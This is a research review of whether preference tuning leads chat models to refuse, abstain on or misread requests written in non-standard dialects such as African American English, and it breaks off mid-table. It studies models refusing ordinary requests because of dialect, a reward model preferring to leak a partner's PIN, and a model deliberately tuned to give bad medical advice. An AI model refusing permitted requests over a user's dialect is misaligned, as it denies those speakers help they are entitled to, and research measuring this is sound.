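# Preference tuning and dialect bias: do chat models treat non-standard dialects as out of distribution?

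## The hypothesis and the background it needs

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are first trained to predict text. Developers then turn them into assistants in a phase called tuning, by training them on good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. Nearly all of that material is in the standard variety of English or another language. But many users write in other varieties. A speaker of African American English (AAE), Singlish or Iraqi Arabic may well type a request the way they would say it.

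There is evidence that chat models serve speakers of non-standard dialects worse. Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 messages from speakers of ten varieties of English, then had native speakers rate the replies. Replies to the eight non-standard varieties rated 25% worse for demeaning content than replies to standard English, 19% worse for stereotyping, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension. Both models have long been superseded, but the study helped to raise the question of what causes the difference.

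One possible cause is tuning itself. On this hypothesis, a model tuned almost wholly on standard language treats a request in dialect as "out of distribution", or unlike the data it learned from, and declines it even though it would have answered the same request in standard English.

### How a chat model is made

Training a chat model begins with a base model, which learns from a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. A base model learns a lot about the world and about language, including dialects, but it makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with another question, because lists of questions are common online.

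In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning, developers train a pretrained model on example requests, each paired with a good answer, until it follows instructions instead of continuing the text. People wrote some of these examples, and other chat models produced many of the rest.

Preference tuning usually comes next. It uses prompts that each have two candidate answers and a label showing which is better. For example, *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025), a study of dialect and preference, discusses the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" One answer refuses and the other gives "1234". The label marks the refusal as better, and a model trained on enough pairs like this becomes more likely to refuse similar requests.

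Developers commonly use preference judgments to train a chat model in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate reward model, which gives a prompt and an answer a single score representing human preference. They then train the chat model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Some developers add a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

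Mire and colleagues note that the judges who supply human feedback are typically crowd workers, and that outsiders know little about who they are. Sometimes the judge is another model. GPT-4 supplied the verdicts for three of the four chat models studied in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024). Ryan and colleagues also point out that a base model's data are largely whatever is online, whereas in tuning the developer chooses the prompts, the example answers and the judges. This explains why tuning attracts so much suspicion, since if those choices shut out a dialect, the developer could have made different ones.

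Finally, a company may place a safety filter around the finished model. This separate classifier reads the prompt or the answer and can block it regardless of what the chat model would have said. Users, and researchers who see only the replies, often cannot tell whether the filter blocked a message or the model refused. But the filter has its own training data, so retuning the chat model would not fix the filter's errors.

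### Dialects and the standard

A dialect is a variety of a language that a group or region shares, with its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. By this definition, the standard variety is also a dialect. It differs from other dialects in that schools, publishers and governments treat it as the norm.

In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, decided to recognise the variety that many of its African American students spoke, and to take it into account when teaching Standard English. During the press debate that followed, the Linguistic Society of America stated in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) that the variety is "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". The Conference on College Composition and Communication, an association of writing teachers, agrees and adds that the obstacle to learning is people's negative attitudes.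 Fleisig and colleagues also question the standard itself. Following the linguist Rosina Lippi-Green, they describe it as an idealised variety that no real community speaks, modelled on writing and "imposed from above". "Non-standard" therefore describes a variety's standing with institutions, not its quality.

Other names for AAE include African American Vernacular English (AAVE), African American Language and Ebonics. Some researchers use White Mainstream English for what others call Standard American English (SAE). According to APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on AAE, some African Americans speak it natively and others as a second variety. AAE varies by region, but its core patterns are common enough to justify one name for all the regional forms.

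Several of those patterns recur in research on chat models. A sentence from APiCS Online's *Value Only habitual function*, an entry on verb marking, contains two of them: "She be telling people she eight." The uninflected *be* is a habitual marker, so the sentence means that she generally tells people this. An AAE speaker who meant that she is doing it right now would leave out the *be*. *She eight* omits the copula, the linking verb *is*. This omission follows a pattern. Roughly, speakers can leave the verb out where SAE allows a contraction (*she's eight*), and they keep it where SAE requires the full verb, as at the end of *I know where she is*.

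A third pattern is negative concord, in which two or more negative words express a single negation. *I ain't seen nobody* means that the speaker has seen no one. Russian and Portuguese work the same way. A reader who assumed that two negatives cancel would get the meaning backwards.

AAE speakers may also leave the *-s* off a verb. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave chat models a request with this feature. The user wants advice about "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies", mentions that "the budget been canceled", and asks whether "y'all" have any tips. The SAE version has *keeps*, *has been* and *you*, and is otherwise identical. Researchers rely heavily on such paired prompts because the content is the same in both, so they can attribute a difference in the replies to form. The weakness of this method is that the dialect text may be unrealistic.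 Kou and colleagues used synthetic dialect text, meaning text generated by rule from standard text, and they warn that it does not match how densely real writers use these features.

The other varieties in this research differ from their standards to different degrees. Singlish grew out of contact between English and Singapore's other languages. *Today I damn pek chek lah* is a complaint about being thoroughly annoyed. *Pek chek* comes from Hokkien, a Chinese variety, and *lah* is a particle that affects the tone of the whole sentence. West African Pidgin, which many linguists class as a language in its own right, changes more of the small words. The phrase "what is one other factor" in an SAE question becomes "wetin na one other factor" in the Pidgin version used in *That Ain't Right* (Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025).

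Iraqi Arabic poses a different problem, because a model could mistake a dialect word for a standard word it knows and not detect anything unfamiliar. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, gives the example of *hwaya*, which means "many" in Iraqi Arabic but looks much like *hiwaya*, "hobby" in Modern Standard Arabic. Results for one variety therefore may not hold for another, and most existing results concern AAE.

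### Where the hypothesis comes from

The hypothesis combines ideas from several papers. No single paper seems to set out all of it, so it can't be attributed to any particular author.

Fleisig and colleagues expected models to treat standard English as the default because it dominates the available training data, but they did not single out tuning. Ryan and colleagues did, and their study is the closest precedent. They had a language model guess secret words from the hints in transcripts of a word-guessing game, played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. Before tuning, the model's accuracy differed between the three groups by about one percentage point. After tuning, the gap reached as much as 17.1 points, because accuracy improved most for American English.

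This striking result supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. The base models guessed only about 5% to 8% of the words correctly, so they may have appeared unbiased only because they could barely do the task. Most of the gap emerged during SFT, and preference tuning added little. The study also measured whether guesses were correct, whereas the hypothesis is about models declining to answer.

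Alseelawi and Aljumaily state the hypothesis most clearly. After one of the 27 systems they tested refused to explain a handful of everyday Iraqi words, they wrote that safety training which leaves out a dialect can "convert that dialect's ordinary vocabulary into anomalous, blockable input". However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the refusal, and they did not compare versions of the model from before and after tuning. Elsewhere in the paper they refer to a "filter", which could mean something outside the chat model.

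### The four premises

Taken apart, the hypothesis comes to four claims:

1. The data that developers use for tuning hold very little dialect.
2. Tuning makes the model's behaviour depend on whether the input looks like those data.
3. When the form of a request is unfamiliar, the model abstains or refuses.
4. Tuning causes this, and not something earlier in training or outside the model.

It needs all four, and each can fail without the others.

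Scarcity is the easiest to check, at least where developers publish their data. Kou and colleagues searched the preference data of two open models for dialect features, and their recognisers flagged 0.81% of the prompts for OLMo-2-7B and 0.64% for Tülu 3. The true share may be lower, since the recognisers flag raw requests too readily. Direct counts are useful because developers' intentions are a poor guide to what a dataset contains. Tülu 2's developers meant its SFT data to be English, but Ryan and colleagues found that about 13% of it was in other languages.

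A count that found plenty of dialect in tuning data would refute the premise, but "plenty" needs a baseline. Kou and colleagues report that dialect features are also rare in chatbot traffic, so tuning data could contain little dialect and still resemble the requests that models receive. Coggins and colleagues describe AAE and West African Pidgin as largely absent from training data in general. If that is right, a low count in the tuning data does little to single out tuning as the cause.

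The hypothesis depends mostly on the premise about dependence on form, because scarcity has no effect by itself. A model that learned Finnish as a base model might follow instructions in Finnish even if all its tuning were in English. Ryan and colleagues found something similar on a reading-comprehension test in nine languages, where tuning never lowered scores significantly, even for Zephyr, whose SFT data were 99.9% English. But on a second test, which required the model to pull answers out of a passage, Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine languages. What a model learns in tuning therefore transfers only sometimes to forms that are rare in the tuning data.

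If the premise holds for dialect, a behaviour taught in SAE should weaken as requests move away from SAE. A small experiment in a December 2025 LessWrong post, *Do LLMs condition safety behaviour on dialect?*, fits that pattern. It used a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, that other researchers had deliberately tuned on bad medical advice in SAE, which makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too. On most of the test prompts, the misbehaviour was milder when the request was in AAE. The original Qwen model scored nearly the same in both dialects. The experiment covered one model family and a short list of prompts, so the safest reading is that tuning can tie behaviour to dialect, and that in this case the developer's own tuning had not visibly done so.

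The premise also implies that other unfamiliar writing, such as text with typos, should do the same damage. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of safety filters for image generators, shows how to make the comparison fair. The researchers added random typos to SAE prompts until the altered prompts differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, by a standard measure of similarity. If filters block the dialect versions more often than the typo versions, the difference needs another explanation. In chat models, the comparison already seems to count against the hypothesis. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that AAE raised models' uncertainty about the next token about as much as random character changes did, but the models answered less accurately on AAE. This suggests that dialect reduces accuracy for some reason beyond being unusual.

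The hypothesis next claims that the model declines the request, either by abstaining (not answering for lack of knowledge, certainty or a clear question) or by refusing (treating the request as harmful or forbidden). If so, the model should decline more of the dialect versions in paired prompts. Equal rates would count against this claim, and a lower rate for dialect would count against it more heavily. It would also count against the claim if the model misread dialect questions and answered them anyway. Coggins and colleagues describe this last pattern in Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which rarely indicated that they had not understood when their answers were wrong. One of them took the West African interjection *Chai*, in a question about NASA, for a scientist's name. The hypothesis does not account for such cases, in which the model serves the user badly by answering.

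There are also signs of the opposite effect. When Mire and colleagues rephrased the PIN question in AAE ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"), one reward model switched from preferring the refusal to preferring the answer that gives the number away. This is a single example, and it comes from a reward model, not a chat model's reply. But Haq and Saldaías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found fewer refusals for prompts in AAE and Singlish across a whole experiment.

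The causal premise is the hardest to test, because you can't tell from a finished model which training stage produced a given habit. Kou and colleagues make this point about closed models, and also about studies that compare only a base model with its final release, since SFT and preference tuning both happen in between. Separating the stages requires a copy of the model from each one. If preference tuning is responsible, the model should treat both versions of a paired prompt alike just before that stage and differently just after it, and adding dialect to the preference data should narrow the gap. Researchers can also do the tuning themselves, as *Aligning to What?* (2025) did to measure models' attitudes to speakers of AAE and SAE.

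If the gap already exists in the base model, that would count against the premise. But base models continue text and have no settled habit of refusing, so the comparison has to use another measure, such as accuracy. If the gap first appears during SFT, a broader version of the hypothesis could still hold, in which tuning causes the gap but the preference data is mostly not responsible. If the refusals come from a safety filter, adding dialect to the chat model's preference data will not stop them.

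## What it means for a dialect to be out of distribution

Calling a dialect out of distribution leaves open which data it is unlike, and in what way. According to *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), there is "little consensus on the formal definition". Applied to a dialect, the phrase can mean at least four things:

- The dialect is rare in the text that the base model learned from.
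- The dialect is rare in the data that developers use for tuning.
- The dialect is costly to predict, because the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next.
- The model handles the dialect differently inside. The same content produces different internal activations, or would change the model's parameters differently during training, depending on the variety.

A dialect may be rare in the tuning data, and a model may predict it poorly, process it differently or answer it badly. Each of these four can be true without the others. The hypothesis about tuning depends on the first, since the other three could all be true of an untuned model.

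The kind of difference a dialect makes also matters. The same researchers divide the features of a text into semantic features, which bear on the right answer, and background features, which do not. For a model that judges whether reviews are positive, *beautifully* is a semantic feature and *movie* is a background one. Going from film reviews to book reviews is mostly a background shift, because *book* replaces *movie* but the words of praise stay the same. Paired prompts are meant to create a pure background shift by changing the form of a text while keeping its content.

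Some dialect forms, such as the Iraqi *hwaya* or an AAE double negative, look familiar but have a different meaning. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, discusses a similar problem called concept drift, in which a link the model learned between a word and a meaning stops holding. Its example is a negative word that becomes slang for something good. A dialect request can therefore be unusual, misleading or both, and a measure of how unusual it is may fail to detect that it is misleading.

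### How much dialect the training data contain

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, measured how much AAE there is in 12 open collections of pretraining text. They ran a classifier trained on Twitter data over the documents and kept those for which AAE was the most likely label. These made up 0.007% of documents in RedPajama and 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is filtered relatively little. *Dialect vs Demographics* gives these two figures as the range for major datasets, but the share in FineWeb-Edu, which contains only highly educational text, was 0.0009%.

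For C4, a widely used collection, the figure was 0.07%. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) cites an earlier estimate that was also 0.07%, but Deas and colleagues followed the earlier study's method, so the match is not independent confirmation.

Even if AAE is a small share of an enormous collection, it can still amount to a lot of text. The classifier flagged about 3.1 million documents in Dolma, though many of them probably contain no AAE, judging by a check that Deas and colleagues made on C4. Three native speakers read 1,054 of the texts flagged there. They found AAE features in 45% of those given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. If only a quarter of the flagged Dolma documents contained AAE, there would still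 be about 780,000 of them.

Much of the remaining AAE poorly represents how people write to a chat model. The native speakers thought that 51% of the texts with AAE features in the filtered version of C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of those did not look human-written. Some came from companies imitating AAE on social media. About 12% of the AAE documents shared substantial runs of words with hip hop lyrics. A base model may therefore have been trained on plenty of AAE but little that resembles an AAE speaker asking for help with a budget.

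Filtering makes AAE even rarer in pretraining data. AAE's share of C4 was 0.11% before the developers removed pages that contained any word on a block list. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove AAE than White Mainstream English. Developers' choices about pretraining data therefore work against AAE even before tuning.

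The best available figures for tuning data are the shares of preference prompts that Kou and colleagues flagged. The table lists them next to the counts of pretraining documents.

| Data | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama, pretraining | Documents classified as AAE | 0.007% |
| OLMo 2's main pretraining mix | Documents classified as AAE | 0.02% |
| C4, pretraining | Documents classified as AAE | 0.07% |
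| Dolma, pretraining | Documents classified as AAE | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2, pretraining | Documents classified as AAE | 0.18% |
| Tülu 3, preference data | Prompts with at least one AAE or Singlish feature | 0.64% |
| OLMo-2-7B, preference data | Prompts with at least one AAE or Singlish feature | 0.81% |

The dialect counts for OLMo 2's pretraining and preference data measure different things. The classifier counts a pretraining document only if AAE is the most likely label for the whole document, whereas a single grammatical feature is enough to flag a preference prompt. The counts show forty times as much dialect in the preference data, the reverse of what the hypothesis needs, but this difference can't be taken at face value.

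The counts of prompts also include many errors. Kou and colleagues ran the same recognisers on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A panel of experts checked 18 of the flagged messages and confirmed only three. The rest were mostly code, names and templates for creative writing. An AI agent checked eight other hits and judged at most two to be dialect. If that proportion held for the preference data, OLMo-2-7B's share would drop from 0.81% to about 0.2%. For comparison, Kou and colleagues estimate that 0.12% of English opening messages in WildChat contain one of the AAE features they audited (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.25%).

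The recognisers also undercount dialect. They leave out the missing copula (*she eight*) and the missing *-s* (*my sister, who keep*), which are among the most familiar features of AAE, because the software could not detect them reliably. The evidence supports the claim that dialect is rare in both tuning and pretraining data, but not that it is rarer in tuning data than in pretraining data or in the messages people send.

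A tuned model that rarely uses a dialect may still be able to produce it. In its ordinary replies after preference tuning, OLMo-2-7B used AAE features at about 1% of their rate in authentic text. When Kou and colleagues explicitly asked it to reply in AAE, that figure rose to 57%.

### What dialect costs a model to predict

Researchers measure how well a base model predicts a text by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token in the text, then averaging these values. This average is the loss, measured in nats. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model predicted the text as well as if it had been choosing among 8 equally likely tokens each time.

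*The Dialect Tax*, by the Oxford researcher Elle, compares the losses of nine base models on ReDial, a benchmark of about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, planning and programming. Each problem has an SAE version and an AAE version, which AAE speakers wrote by rephrasing the original. The models come from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and have 1 to 12 billion parameters. Every model had a higher loss on the AAE versions, by about 0.56 nats per token on average, with gaps from 0.47 to 0.66 for individual models.

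Because perplexity is an exponential of loss, a difference in loss becomes a ratio of perplexities:

$$\frac{\text{perplexity on AAE}}{\text{perplexity on SAE}} = \frac{e^{L_{AAE}}}{e^{L_{SAE}}} = e^{L_{AAE}-L_{SAE}} = e^{0.56} \approx 1.75$$

So if a model had a perplexity of 8 on the SAE version of a problem, it would have a perplexity of about 14 on the AAE version. The ratio of AAE to SAE perplexity is about 1.6 for the model with the smallest gap and 1.9 for the model with the largest. The difference compounds over a text, so if both versions in the first example were 20 tokens long, the model would assign the AAE version a probability roughly 73,000 times lower (e^(20 × 0.56)).

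How much perplexity rises depends on the text as well as the dialect. Elle also calculated typical perplexity ratios for a wider set of models, including tuned ones. Perplexity on AAE was 1.65 times that on SAE for ReDial, 2.89 times for tweets and 3.13 times for synthetic text. The ratio was 4.92 for synthetic Singlish and 1.46 for synthetic Chicano English. The higher perplexity of the synthetic versions may come partly from the rules that generate them, which can combine features in ways no speaker would.

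The same measurements show that a language can be rare without being hard to predict. Elle translated the ReDial problems into Khmer, which has little text online, and perplexity per token fell to 0.38 of its value on the SAE original. Khmer is surely not more familiar to these models than English. Perplexity probably fell because tokenizers break Khmer writing into many small fragments, most of which are easy to guess from the ones before. Comparisons within English are safer, though AAE tweets also take slightly more tokens per word than their SAE versions.

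A text can also be hard to predict without being hard to classify. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* gives an example with two older models. The perplexity of GPT-2 trained on film reviews separated those reviews from Yelp reviews of businesses almost perfectly, scoring 98.7 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. Yet RoBERTa, trained to recognise positive and negative film reviews, was slightly more accurate on the Yelp reviews (94.4%) than on film reviews (93.8%).

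In another test, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Perplexity again separated the familiar dataset from the new one, with a score of 94.6, but this time accuracy fell by 22.6 points. Perplexity detected both changes but did not usefully predict which one would hurt accuracy. Likewise, the 0.56-nat gap shows that AAE is less predictable for these base models, but it does not show that they will answer AAE requests badly, let alone decline them.

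### What happens inside the model

Before looking for differences in how models process dialect, Elle checked that the paired texts had the same meaning, using EmbeddingGemma. This separate model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A similarity score of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Synthetic versions in five dialects, including AAE and Singlish, all scored above 0.98 against their SAE originals. AAE tweets scored 0.92 against human-written SAE versions, while unrelated texts averaged 0.41.

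These scores are reassuring about the pairs, but they are weaker evidence about the chat models. EmbeddingGemma comes from the Gemma 3 family, and its success doesn't prove that a Llama or Qwen model extracts the same meaning. A high score can also hide an important mistake, since misreading one negative may barely change a long text's embedding.

Elle therefore also looked at the language models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. The SAE and dialect versions began far apart because they consist of different tokens. They became much more similar in the middle layers, then separated again near the output, where the model predicts the next word. Even at the last layer, dialect versions were closer to SAE than versions altered by 10 of the 11 kinds of noise and translation that Elle tried.

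But the models' hidden states still encode which variety the input is in. Elle trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether a ReDial problem was in SAE or AAE from the model's hidden state just before it answered. For nine tuned models, the probe was right at least 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It still did well when Elle fed the text in character by character.

The probe result shows that information about dialect is present in the model, but not that it affects the reply. A good model should be able to tell varieties apart, just as it can tell French from English, because a habitual *be* only makes sense to a reader who knows which grammar is being used. A dialect that the model recognises easily may even be familiar to it.

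*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) provides evidence that models do use the difference. It tested six instruction-tuned models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, on AAE tweets and SAE versions produced by Google's Gemini. After the AAE text "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room" as a continuation. Across the tweets, all six tended to favour SAE continuations even when the preceding text was in AAE.

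The researchers then averaged the difference between the hidden states for AAE and SAE over 7,000 pairs to get a "dialect direction" for each layer. Adding it to the activations in four layers made the models favour matching AAE continuations more often, and it worked about twice as well as the best alternative they tried. The internal difference therefore affects what a model writes, at least when it continues a text. Since all six models were already tuned, we can't tell from this experiment whether tuning created that difference. The experiment also tested only the wording of continuations, not whether a model will answer a question.

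Elle's last internal measure compares the gradients that documents produce during training. A document's gradient gives the direction in which to move each of the model's parameters to make that document more predictable. If only content mattered, the two versions of a problem would produce nearly the same gradient. Elle compressed the gradients to 8,192 numbers and compared their directions in the nine base models. The average similarity was 0.35 between the two versions of the same problem and 0.57 between two unrelated SAE problems.

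Changing the dialect altered the gradient more than changing the problem did. Averaged over models and tasks, the AAE pairs were 2.64 standard deviations below the unrelated pairs. Elle takes this to mean that dialect text is harder to learn from than unrelated SAE text.

That conclusion goes too far. The "unrelated" problems come from the same benchmark, so they share a style and a multiple-choice format, and a gradient reflects every token in a document, including those that don't matter for the answer. Two SAE problems may have similar gradients mainly because both would train the model to write standard exam questions. A different gradient direction also does not necessarily mean slower learning, which Elle did not test.

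The comparison with random noise points the same way. Elle altered the SAE problems in five ways and measured how far each altered version fell below the same baseline:

| Change to the SAE text | Standard deviations from unrelated SAE problems | Perplexity compared with SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 5% of characters | −1.06 | 1.36 |
| Insert random characters at a 5% rate | −1.40 | 1.58 |
| Delete 15% of characters | −2.58 | 2.06 |
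| Rewrite in AAE | −2.64 | 1.65 |
| Capitalise letters at random | −2.88 | 1.41 |
| Capitalise every other letter | −3.36 | 0.92 |

AAE changes the gradient about as much as deleting 15% of the characters does. Capitalising every other letter changes it more than either, even though it leaves all the words intact and makes the text slightly easier to predict per token than the original. A text can therefore produce very different gradients without being hard to predict, and the gradient seems to respond strongly to any surface change.

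### Recognising a dialect and still answering less well

Together, these results are puzzling because the model's answers get worse in AAE even though it can distinguish AAE from SAE almost perfectly. Its hidden states for the two versions are also close, and a related model gives them almost the same meaning. On ReDial, putting the problems in AAE lowered tuned models' accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while noise and translation lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. Stronger models also did worse on AAE. GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, got 91.1% of the SAE problems right and 88.0% of the AAE ones.

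The puzzle itself calls for some caution, because Elle tested similarity of meaning on tweets and synthetic text but tested accuracy on reasoning problems. Nobody checked whether the models had understood the particular problems they got wrong. A model could understand the topic of a problem and nearly all its details but misread one verb that decides the answer, and then it would be an exaggeration to say the model understands the meaning.

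Even so, "out of distribution" explains the accuracy loss poorly if it means only that AAE looks unusual. Deleting 15% of a text's characters makes it harder to predict than switching it to AAE does and disturbs the gradient about as much, yet it reduces accuracy less. Translating the text into another language also reduced accuracy less than switching it to AAE, although *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* predicts that large models will cope with mild changes and fail more abruptly under severe ones, such as a change of language.

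A problem's unfamiliarity, measured by how different its AAE and SAE gradients are, does not predict mistakes either. Across 10,800 results from the nine base models, the correlation between gradient similarity and answering both versions correctly was −0.013. The correlation was weak in each model, positive in some and negative in others.

Perplexity measures *p(x)*, the probability of a request *x*, but accuracy and refusal depend on *p(y | x)*, the probability of each possible reply *y* to that request. A low *p(x)* does not determine the reply. The model might answer as usual, misunderstand, or decline, depending on what it learned to do with such requests. It is therefore fair to call AAE input out of distribution for these models, as long as one names the measure, but this does not explain how the models respond.

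The hypothesis's proposed explanation is that tuning teaches models to decline what looks unfamiliar. The loss and gradient results cannot support this explanation because they come from base models. They show that AAE was harder to predict and produced different gradients before tuning. The probe has the opposite limitation because Elle ran it only on tuned models. Elle trained no models and accepts that the experiments cannot identify at which stage the disparities arise. Tuning could still teach models to decline in response to an existing difference without making that difference larger.

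## Abstention, refusal and misunderstanding, and how a dialect effect is measured

Researchers test whether models decline dialect requests more often, but a request can fail in several ways, and studies often count different failures as the same kind.

Suppose a tenant who speaks AAE writes to a chat model: "My landlord ain't fixed nothing since March. I still gotta pay him full rent?" A good reply would say that the rules depend on where the tenant lives and explain the options. The table gives five worse replies.

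| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | The model declines for lack of knowledge, certainty or a clear question | "I don't know whether you still owe the full rent." |
| Refusal | The model judges the request harmful or forbidden | "I can't help you avoid paying rent." |
| Block by a safety filter | A separate classifier stops the message or the answer | "Our usage policy doesn't allow this message." |
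| Request for clarification | The model asks what the user means before it answers | "Do you mean your landlord hasn't made any repairs since March?" |
| Confident answer to a misread question | The model gets the meaning wrong and doesn't notice | "Yes. Your landlord has kept up with repairs since March, so you have no reason to pay less." |

The hypothesis predicts abstention and refusal. A block doesn't count, since it comes from outside the chat model. Asking for clarification supports the hypothesis weakly at most. The model does hold back its answer, but the tenant can still get one by replying, and a question is sometimes the best response to an unclear message. The misreading, in which the model takes *ain't* and *nothing* to cancel out, counts against the hypothesis.

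### How studies merge the outcomes

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query". This covers both "I don't know" and a refusal on grounds of harm, which makes sense in a survey of all the occasions when a model should hold back. But if a model abstains more often when users write in a dialect, that could mean either that it was unsure what they meant or that it took them to be dangerous.

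Other studies count abstentions and requests for clarification together. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, put 720 shopping questions to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, in SAE and five other varieties of English. They recorded "unsureness" when Rufus asked for more details or said it lacked some information, and they recorded wrong answers separately. Unsureness was significantly higher for Indian and Singaporean English than for SAE, but not for AAE. Wrong answers were significantly more common for all three, so measuring unsureness alone would have missed the difference for AAE.

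Many of the wrong answers came from the missing copula. When a question about a product had the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got it wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6%). Without the verb ("This jacket machine washable?"), it ignored the question and searched for other products in 25 of 36 cases (69%). A study that counted only declined requests would have missed these errors.

Coggins and colleagues merged the outcomes differently, by scoring every reply as correct or incorrect. A model that asked what a Pidgin question meant would get the same zero as one that invented an answer. They acknowledge that this may oversimplify clarifying replies and partial answers.

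Counting requests for clarification as refusals also affects the lower refusal rates in *Dialect vs Demographics*, which seemed to contradict the hypothesis. Haq and Saldaías asked models to complete unfinished sentences from Wikipedia and searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and "provide the full prompt". Of the 1,743 replies that failed to complete the sentence, 38 were explicit policy refusals. The other 1,705 were "soft refusals", which include requests for the rest of the sentence. Such requests are closer to clarification than to refusal.

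The choice of comparison matters even more. All the refusals came from one model, Gemma 3 12B, which gave about 2,200 replies in each condition. It produced 630 soft refusals when users stated in SAE that they were Black, and 116 when the instruction was in AAE and the user stated no identity. Those two prompts differ in stated identity as well as dialect. When the instruction was in SAE and the user stated no identity, the model produced 95 soft refusals. Compared with that baseline, AAE brought slightly more soft refusals, and only Singlish, with 16, brought clearly fewer.

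Counting refusals automatically also introduces errors. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, tested an existing refusal detector that had not been trained on those languages. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed refusals and false alarms, was below 70 out of 100, while a detector trained on African languages scored above 90. Dialects could cause the same problem, because some models reply to Pidgin in Pidgin, and a list of standard phrases may miss a refusal written that way.

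### Whether abstention and refusal are separate inside a model

Merging abstention and refusal would matter less if models produced both in the same way. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, tested whether they do in three tuned open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They began with three sets of questions, each mixing answerable and unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions lacked the necessary evidence in one set, had no mathematical solution in another, and rested on a false premise in the third.

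For each set, they averaged the model's hidden states at the end of the unanswerable prompts and subtracted the average for the answerable ones:

$$\Delta = \bar{h}_{\text{unanswerable}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answerable}}$$

The three differences were partly similar, and their main shared component was the "abstention direction". Subtracting the average for ordinary instructions from the average for harmful requests gave a "refusal direction". The researchers then added or subtracted these directions while the models wrote, a method called steering.

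Adding the abstention direction made the models abstain on 78% to 100% of questions they had previously answered. On trivia questions from a dataset not used to find the direction, the rate was 88% to 93%. A random direction of the same size never produced an abstention rate above 13%.

Adding the refusal direction also made models decline, but they gave different reasons. One question asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra). Llama replied that there was no record of such a person when the abstention direction was added, and "I can't provide information on that" when the refusal direction was added. Across the three models, 87% to 96% of replies under abstention steering gave reasons related to knowledge or a faulty question, while at least 96% of those under refusal steering used safety language.

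The two behaviours are still connected. When Lim and colleagues subtracted the abstention direction, the models stopped refusing 72% to 100% of a set of harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before. Removing the part of the abstention direction that overlapped with the refusal direction weakened this effect in Qwen and Gemma but not detectably in Llama, and did not eliminate it in any of them.

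Related work also suggests that different types of refusal rely on a partly shared mechanism. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the two types share a commitment to decline, and that the features specific to each emerge sharply in the final layers. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, distinguished between unclear questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge, and harmful requests. Steering the model along the direction for one category also changed how often it declined the others.

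However, steering is much less precise than tuning, which can apparently change abstention while sparing refusal. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) changed when Qwen3-4B abstained by training it on a single example. The training update was almost unrelated to the one that would increase refusals (a cosine similarity of −0.03, where 0 means no relation). Afterwards, the model refused 98.4% of the harmful test requests, up from 93.8%, and none of the harmless ones.

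These results are a reason for dialect studies to count abstention and refusal separately. They also suggest that tuning aimed at one may sometimes shift the other. Lim and colleagues did not test dialect prompts, so we can't tell from their experiments whether dialect affects either one.

### How much current models differ in abstaining

Models differ greatly in how readily they abstain, even on the same questions in standard English. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate and check 194 multiple-choice questions based on research papers about the Arctic. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering". One version of each question included a correct answer among the four, and the other replaced it with a wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct choice. Eight models answered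 each version three times.

| Model | Abstained with a correct answer present | Abstained with the correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
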